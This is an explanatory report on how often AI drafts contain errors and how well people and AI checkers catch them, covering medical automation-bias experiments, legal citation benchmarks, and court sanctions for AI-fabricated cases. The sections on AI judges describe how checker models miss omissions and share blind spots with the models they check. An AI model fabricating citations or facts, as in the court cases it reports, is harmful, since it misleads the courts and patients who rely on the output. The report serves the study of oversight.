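An error rate for AI means little without the rate for people doing the same task, judged by the same standard. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same consultations, judged by the same yes-or-no question. The 11-point difference is a better guide than the 31% alone to what a clinic would gain or lose by switching. Their own study included no notes by doctors, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than the people they might replace.

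A baseline can also make AI look worse. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI-written notes for handing over emergency patients scored 4.52 out of 5 for correctness, while physicians' notes scored 4.90. Without the physicians' score, 4.52 would seem nearly perfect.

The comparison is fair only if people and AI work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how much time they had. Reviewers should also not know which outputs came from AI, since those who expect a machine to make things up may look harder for fabrications.

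The choice of people to compare AI against also matters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a test of general ability, but a hospital needs to know how its own doctors perform at the end of a long shift.

Even with a good baseline, people and models with the same average error rate can make different mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions meant to be easy, compared people and models across 19 categories and found that models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better (a correlation of −0.64). A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the person's mistake rather than a flaw in the question. If the same pattern holds for professional work, a supervisor who has learned where junior colleagues make mistakes may look in the wrong places when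 checking an AI draft.

### Questions to ask of any rate

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority, cites a finding that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Before relying on a figure like that, a reader should ask:

- Which output? These were answers straight from the tools, before any lawyer had checked them, so the figure can't show how many errors reach a judge.
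- Which unit? A query. One answer can contain many claims, and the share of claims that were wrong is probably lower.
- Which standard? It depends on whether a hallucination includes a real case that doesn't support the point, which in the Colombian test made the difference between 1.6% and 46.8%.
- Which model, and when? The evaluation first appeared in May 2024, so the products it tested are more than two years old.
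- Compared with whom? *Commit or Abstain?* sets the figure beside general-purpose models, which hallucinated at least 58% of the time, but not beside lawyers who had researched the same questions themselves.

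## How well people catch errors in AI drafts

In the office example, we assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong documents they read. Experiments with real reviewers suggest that this figure is often too high.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a parent writes to a family doctor about a sick child, and an AI system drafts a reply with general advice on stomach viruses. To check the draft properly, including for what it leaves out, the doctor has to go back to the message and the child's record, work out what the illness might be, and decide what a good reply would contain. That is most of the work of writing the reply. Reading only the draft is much quicker, but every sentence about stomach viruses could be accurate even if the child has diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes that also causes vomiting.

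Some AI output is easier to check than other output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, points out that a doctor can look at a suspicious spot that software has marked on a scan. Checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

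Automation bias is much older than language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained the bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. A busy reviewer has to ration attention, and a draft seems to need less of it if it reads well or if earlier drafts were mostly correct. This is partly reasonable, since a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts has good grounds to expect that the next one is fine. But it means that attention may be at its lowest when an error finally comes.

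People who know that language models make things up still seem to be at risk of being swayed by them. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of a group of trainee general practitioners in Germany said they had seen models do this, and some named fluent answers as a source of bias. One insisted on never simply adopting an AI answer. Three admitted that an AI answer had nearly swayed them strongly.

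### Eighteen messages, four errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In a simulation, they asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review replies to 18 messages, edit them as needed and send them. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug.

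In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. If the office that read all of its 1,000 documents had caught only a third of the errors, it would have missed 67 of the 100 wrong documents instead of 20.

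For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent it without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

The study was small and had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some participants might have overlooked the blood clot even without an AI draft, so it is unclear how much automation bias contributed to the low catch rate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, but they did not test this by varying the number of good drafts.

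### Why omissions are harder to see

An omission gives reviewers nothing to look up, and a draft can also distract them from the gap with what looks like a complete answer to a different question. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two ways automation bias does harm: people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them.

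The best evidence for the latter comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same images without AI. The readers seem to have taken the missing prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. The size of the drop makes it hard to dismiss, although the experiment was small and deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

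Biro's study is less informative on this point. Fifteen of the 20 physicians failed to flag the missed ketoacidosis, compared with about 13 for each of the other errors, and a difference of two people could easily be due to chance.

AI drafts may also leave out questions that clinicians would ask. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared model-written replies to patients with clinicians' own. The clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. A clinician reviewing a draft can easily overlook a missing question, because the draft already offers an answer.

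### Experiments with wrong advice

Several experiments have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and compared their performance with how they do when the advice is right. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group's suggestions contained serious errors in three of the six cases, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

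Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians with a systematically biased AI model. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the model's advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. Because every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first, the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the gaps.

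Experience seems to help elsewhere too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less susceptible to automation bias, though the sample is too small to estimate the difference reliably.

People also miss errors that come from other people. Sánchez reports that when another group of researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, it harmed their accuracy about equally. A junior doctor's confident but mistaken draft might get past a reviewer as easily as an AI's, but AI changes how many such drafts the reviewer receives.

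The share of wrong advice in these experiments is also far higher than most users would see. It was half of the cases in the ChatGPT trial's error group and 30% of the later mammograms. A trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), used a real model's mistakes instead. Pathologists read cases with and without the model, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Adopting the wrong answer met the study's strict definition of harm in only 12 observations, or one in ten of the model's errors and one in 440 of all observations.

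This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the planted-error studies, that reviewers always stop paying attention when errors are rare. If that were true, the pathologists should have done badly, and they didn't. However, they were experts who could examine the tissue images themselves, while a doctor checking a drafted reply late in the day often has to reconstruct the case first.

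Almost all of these experiments are medical, so applying them to lawyers or programmers, who often have quicker checks available, involves some guesswork.

### What careful review costs

AI drafts are attractive mainly because they save time, and reading them more carefully uses up some of that time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York who received AI drafts of replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The system also wrote drafts for every message that needed no reply, and 80% of messages got no reply.

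Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, 24 seconds less than the median for those written from scratch (355), according to NYU Stern. But professionals rejected about four drafts for each one they used, so spending even six seconds looking at each rejected draft would erase the saving. They also chose when to use a draft, presumably when it fitted the message well, so the 24 seconds may overstate what drafts would save on a typical message.

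The New York figures come from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth tested newer ones, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The researchers set aside about 144,000 of their 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians as training data and tested the models on a few hundred messages. A second AI model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have had to add or delete. With the best models, clinicians would make about 25% to 26% fewer edits than when writing from scratch.

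The human baseline is also low. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it saved only 24% of edits. Clinicians write different replies to the same message, so a lot of the editing would reflect preference rather than error. This makes the reviewer's job harder, because the few changes that matter for safety are mixed in with many that don't.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the messages themselves. This is a prediction, since the researchers did not time anyone and left that to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor has to change less than 30% of it.

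Other studies found similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found low use in live pilots, a nearly universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. That relief may be valuable in itself, but clinicians would also feel it if the drafts led them to check less.

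### Where future reviewers come from

Catching errors takes skill, and people may lose that skill if AI does the work for them. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

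The fall is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, but its cause is uncertain. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill, rather than change their habits, in three months. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist objects that one person's detection rate can vary by 8% or more by chance, but such variation matters less in a result pooled from 19 people.

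A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among inexperienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. Neither group's performance after AI differed significantly from its starting level.

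The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their result also doesn't rule out a modest lasting loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Neither study measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which matters most for checking.

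Firms can also run short of reviewers more slowly, by no longer training them. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to judge work by doing junior tasks, such as drafting routine memos, answering easy messages and fixing small bugs, and that AI takes over these tasks first. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but runs short of reviewers years later, when its current experts retire. A firm that does train juniors may lose them to a rival that didn't, so every firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

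Having juniors review AI drafts may not solve the problem, since the mammography experiment suggests that beginners are the most easily misled by wrong advice. But the inexperienced Norwegian doctors worked with AI for months with no measurable harm to their unaided performance.

Evidence on jobs is mixed. A Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October 2026, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. Even a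 clear fall in junior hiring wouldn't be enough to support the argument, which also depends on the remaining juniors learning less or too few of them becoming experts. Employment figures can't show that yet.

### Designing a better review

Shorter drafts might help people catch a larger share of errors, because there is less to read and there are fewer places where an error could occur. Burdick's colleagues report that they save time on short drafts, but the patient-message studies did not test whether shortening a draft improves error detection. A shorter draft could also omit more.

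A second reader should help, but two readers may still miss many errors. For an error that 13 of Biro's 20 physicians missed, there is a 41% chance that two of them, picked at random and reading separately, would both have missed it. Adding the second reader would raise the catch rate from 35% to 59% and double the reading time. Swedish breast screening already uses two readers as standard, but evidence about reading scans may not apply to AI drafts.

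Planted errors are so far mainly a research tool. An organisation could add known errors to everyday work, see how many its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anything goes out. This would measure the catch rate, which is otherwise almost impossible to know, and might keep reviewers alert. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within ten points requires roughly 60 planted errors, or 3,000 documents if one in 50 contains a planted error. The experiments described above used planted errors to measure reviewers once, and did not test whether planting errors regularly makes people better at checking.

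*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested links to evidence more directly. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

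In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who had already been persuaded may have judged the sources more favorably. No group saw the AI's answers without links, so the study can't show whether the links themselves helped or harmed. It does show that forming an opinion first, as many people recommend, doesn't reliably protect against the AI's errors.

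In the study of 457 clinicians, adding images that explained the biased model's advice did not significantly protect them from following it either.

A warning about the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also received a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a green, amber or red traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

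The trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light, and the true benefit could be quite small. The light showed the average of ratings from three other AI models, so a physician who relies on it is protected only from errors those models can detect.

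## How well AI checks AI

AI models like those behind the traffic light now check a lot of other AI output, because they can read far more than people can. How many errors they catch depends mostly on the type of error and the evidence available to them.

### Four kinds of checker

The simplest checker looks up a reference in a database, which can establish whether the case or paper exists and whether the name belongs to the reference. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in a blog post about their citation research, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that a lookup settles only two of their five kinds of error, non-existent cases and mismatched names. Finding wrong page numbers, altered quotations and rulings that don't support the point they are cited for requires the text of the opinion.

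Other checkers compare a draft with its source. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this for summaries of hospital stays. It splits a summary into short statements, searches the patient's record for up to 50 facts relevant to each, and uses a language model to judge whether those facts support the statement. In one example, a summary gave septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. The system rejected the statement because the record showed that doctors had done it for a procedure.

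An AI judge is a second language model that reads the whole draft, often with its source or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict or a score. It is easy to set up because it needs little more than a prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested a search agent that keeps a list of every citation, quotation and claimed ruling in a legal text and marks each as correct, wrong or pending. After each search, the agent updates the list and decides what to look up next, for up to 30 steps.

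Unlike people, all four can keep pace with AI output. To test their system, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement, so checking a summary of 30 statements would take one clinician more than an hour. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) paid about six cents for 5,003 judgements by Jev, an AI model that returns only probabilities, not text. It finished in 29 seconds and was often about as accurate as language models that cost at least 16 times as much.

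Many errors are also easier to detect than to avoid. A model that cites a case from memory has to recall its name, volume and page, while a checker with a database only has to look it up. In the hospital study, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the AI summaries and checked them. It could catch some of its own mistakes, presumably because it checked one statement at a time with the relevant parts of the record beside it.

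### Planted errors in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well AI finds bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from US federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided and checked these by hand. The 1,300 items contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. They tested five models on 390 of the items, with and without the search agent, and also ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.

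A checker can catch every error by flagging everything, so the catch rate has to be read together with precision, the share of flags that are right. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

If a quarter of citations are wrong, a checker that flags every citation has a catch rate of 100%, a precision of 25% and an F1 score of 40%.

| Checker | Precision | Catch rate | F1 |
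|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with search agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

With the search agent, GPT-5 found most of the errors, but 59% of its flags were false alarms. Only about a quarter of Opus 4.8's flags were false alarms, but it missed 37% of the errors. Opus has the higher F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision (the share of flags that are right) and catch rate. A lawyer who could be fined for citing one fake case might reasonably prefer GPT-5 despite the false alarms. Newer models now exist and may do better on both measures.

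GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and each excerpt contains about 3.5 citations. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, with over 1,000 citations, would take more than 4,000 steps. The agent hit its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Of the missed errors the researchers examined, 36.7% were ones the agent hadn't finished checking when it ran out of steps. A higher step limit would probably catch some of these errors.

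A larger budget would help less with wrong page numbers, the type of error GPT-5 was worst at catching. It caught only about half of them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, because official page numbers often appear only in commercial databases. The same gaps cause false alarms. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that were missing from CourtListener, the free database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding.

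GPT-5 also caught 83.2% of the rulings that didn't support the point, but this figure probably overstates its ability. Most of those errors came from the 300 AI-written statements, of which 258 were wrong. A checker that rejected all 300 would have been right about 86% of them without reading any cases.

### Why better drafts make a checker look worse

Suppose a checker catches 90% of bad items and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 20% of 1,000 items are bad, it flags 180 of the 200 bad ones and 40 of the 800 good ones, so about 82% of its flags are right.

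Now suppose the drafts improve until only 0.5% are bad. Of 10,000 items, 50 are bad and the checker flags 45 of them. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 good ones, so only about 8% of its flags, or one in 12, are right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

A precision of 8% can still be useful, because the reviewer reads 543 items instead of 10,000 and sees 45 of the 50 bad ones. But a reviewer who has dismissed 11 flags in a row may dismiss the twelfth even if that item is bad.

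The legal benchmark needs the same correction, because about a quarter of its citations are wrong. If each flag refers to one citation, the published figures imply that Opus 4.8 flagged about 6% of the correct citations and GPT-5 about 40%. In a set of briefs where 5% of citations were wrong, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 76% to about a third for Opus and from 41% to about 10% for GPT-5.

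### Checking a summary against the patient's record

The best published result for the hospital checker looks much stronger. Fox and colleagues report 93.2% agreement with clinicians on the statements in AI-written summaries, slightly above the 92.7% in the 2025 preprint. The judge models were all open models with at most 70 billion parameters, according to the study's data page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). The leading models of late 2026 might do better.

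The preprint suggests that the system outperforms the average clinician, because clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5% of statements. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the system was compared with the majority view of several clinicians, while each clinician was compared with another individual who also made mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, two clinicians who each match the majority view 92% of the time, and who err independently, will agree with each other only about 85% of the time. That is close to the 84.7% agreement between clinicians that Chung and colleagues measured on full sentences, where the system scored 92.7%. The system therefore seems about as good as a clinician at this task.

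Overall agreement is also a poor measure of the catch rate. In the preprint's sample summary, the system found 27 of 30 statements supported, so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with it 90% of the time. The unsupported statements are harder to judge, and clinicians often disagree about them. When at least one clinician called a statement unsupported, agreement between clinicians was only about a third. Selecting statements this way is bound to lower the figure, but a checker still often has no settled answer to match where errors are most likely.

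The system also treats the patient's record as true, although records contain misdiagnoses and outdated, copied-forward text. It can raise a false alarm when a clinician adds something learned at the bedside that isn't in the record yet. Other medical documents can be unreliable too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as reference answers and found that every one differed materially from the transcript of its consultation.

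### What AI judges don't notice is missing

Chung and colleagues state that their system doesn't look for omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges can find them. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies they removed a fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty copy below the correct note, where guessing would give 50%.

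With a correct copy to compare against, eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts and 50% to 63% on omissions. In real use a judge has no correct copy, which makes the task harder. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Yes-or-no judges that were also told to check for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission and about 32% of correct notes, so the instruction mostly made them flag more notes whether or not anything was missing.

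Breaking the question into steps worked better. One program listed the important facts in the transcript before it saw the note, then checked whether the note contained each one. It caught 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt with instructions to follow the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The list has to be selective, because no real note includes everything a patient said. A cruder program that listed about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the correct notes.

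Limits on the judges may explain part of their poor performance. All eight versions used the same GPT-family model, which could not reason before answering. When the researchers let it reason under one unsuccessful prompt, the score on pairs with an omission rose from 55% to 67%, and this became the prompt that caught 36.9%. A Gemini model, tested on two of the eight versions, caught about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms, but it was still much better at finding added or altered facts.

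Human reviewers may not have this weakness. The physicians in the patient-message experiment missed omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors will get past both. If the second misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, 6% will escape. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 10% will escape.

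Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An AI judge will approve mistakes it shares with the model it is checking. It will also mark down correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself, so a weak checker can raise false alarms about a stronger model's work.

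The 60% figure describes which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong. It doesn't show how often they are wrong together, which matters more for a panel of judges that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then used a standard formula from survey statistics to convert the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

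independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. Nine judges therefore provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than one item, on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in 11. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. A panel is still somewhat useful when the user doesn't know in advance which judge is best. The people also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

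Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer models in September and October 2026. They took the 84 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same material. These three models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so in 94.8%. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to a second judge often cut costs by more than half, but when that judge was one of the three cheaper models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

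These were ratings of qualities such as how good an essay or reply is. Most of the confident errors on items with several human raters were on items where those raters had disagreed. The models may all have missed a convention that the raters followed but the instructions left out. The 96% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how often a second model would overlook a wrong drug dose.

Giving an AI checker outside evidence seems to help more than adding other models. Access to search raised GPT-5's catch rate for citation errors by 26 points with no change of model, while adding eight judges to the best one in Kohli's study raised accuracy by 0.2 points. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a case database helps because it doesn't share the training data that led a model to invent a case. Formal proof checkers and automated code tests have the same advantage, since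 they apply fixed rules instead of relying on another model's judgment.

### The work left for people

AI is best at checking whether something exists or matches a source it can read. In the legal benchmark, every model except the smallest found more than 80% of non-existent cases and mismatched names. People still have to rule out the false alarms, which may require a paid database.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, because even experts disagree. The best catch rates also come from tests that use artificial errors. A reviewer who has time to read only some sources should start with those behind the most important claims, whether or not the checker flagged them.

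Checking relevance is even harder to automate. None of the five kinds of planted error involves a real, accurately described case that is the wrong one to cite. A lawyer has to judge relevance from the facts of the dispute and the other side's likely arguments.

To catch omissions, a person has to decide what the document should contain, preferably before reading the draft. An AI checker can then look for each item, but a pass is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Fox and colleagues found a confirmed omission in 15.4% of the notes from commercial AI scribes, or 154 in every 1,000. If the best checker from the companion study performed as well on such notes as it did in the test, it would flag 57 of those 154, along with about 52 correct notes. Of the 891 notes it passed, 97 (about 11%) would still lack something important. The real result could be worse, because the checker's settings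 didn't carry over from the test notes to real ones and needed recalibrating.

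## Court filings

More people check a court filing before it has an effect than check most of the work AI now does. A lawyer signs the brief, opposing counsel is paid to refute it, a judge and law clerks read both sides, and a higher court may review the result. Courts also publish many of their decisions, so the public record of AI errors that the signing lawyer missed is unusually good.

### From signature to appeal

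In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it, including people who represent themselves. By signing, they certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports their legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears that state's corporate disputes, has a similar rule. One of its judges, Will (2026), wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that a lawyer can't meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, let alone on an AI program.

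Opposing counsel has the strongest motive to look for errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers pointed out that the cases did not exist, but the passenger's lawyers kept defending them. Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), an article for the non-profit that runs CourtListener, reports that appeals courts now quote that line to lawyers.

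Judges and their clerks can look up cases too, but they have little time for it. Liu and colleagues note that US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that speakers at a Stanford conference described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings, with three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer.

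An appeal can correct a ruling that rests on false law, but only if someone appeals, and appeal briefs can contain errors too. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with fabricated quotations and assertions and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". According to Vaquill, the court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

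### A record of the errors courts noticed

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were really an issue. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he calls a judgment call. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the database had reached 2,334 entries by late November 2026, more than three times the roughly 712 of December 2025.

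That total can only go up, but the number of new decisions per quarter seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. The fall will probably shrink as Charlotin finds more cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, about 230 more than he had listed in December 2025. Courts issued some of those 230 or so in the last days of the year, but he must have found others late. Another 86 decisions would bring the third quarter level with the first.

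Still, the decline looks real when we compare counts made at a similar stage. In late January 2026, Charlotin already listed 50 decisions from the previous 15 days, or more than three a day. The 117 decisions from the fourth quarter come to a little over two a day, even though he had more time to find them.

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". As recently as April, he said in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that the rate was still increasing. If lawyers used AI more over the same months, as surveys suggest, errors per AI-drafted brief probably fell faster than the count did. Alternatively, judges may have become less inclined to write about errors that no longer surprise them, or the errors may have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless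 Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

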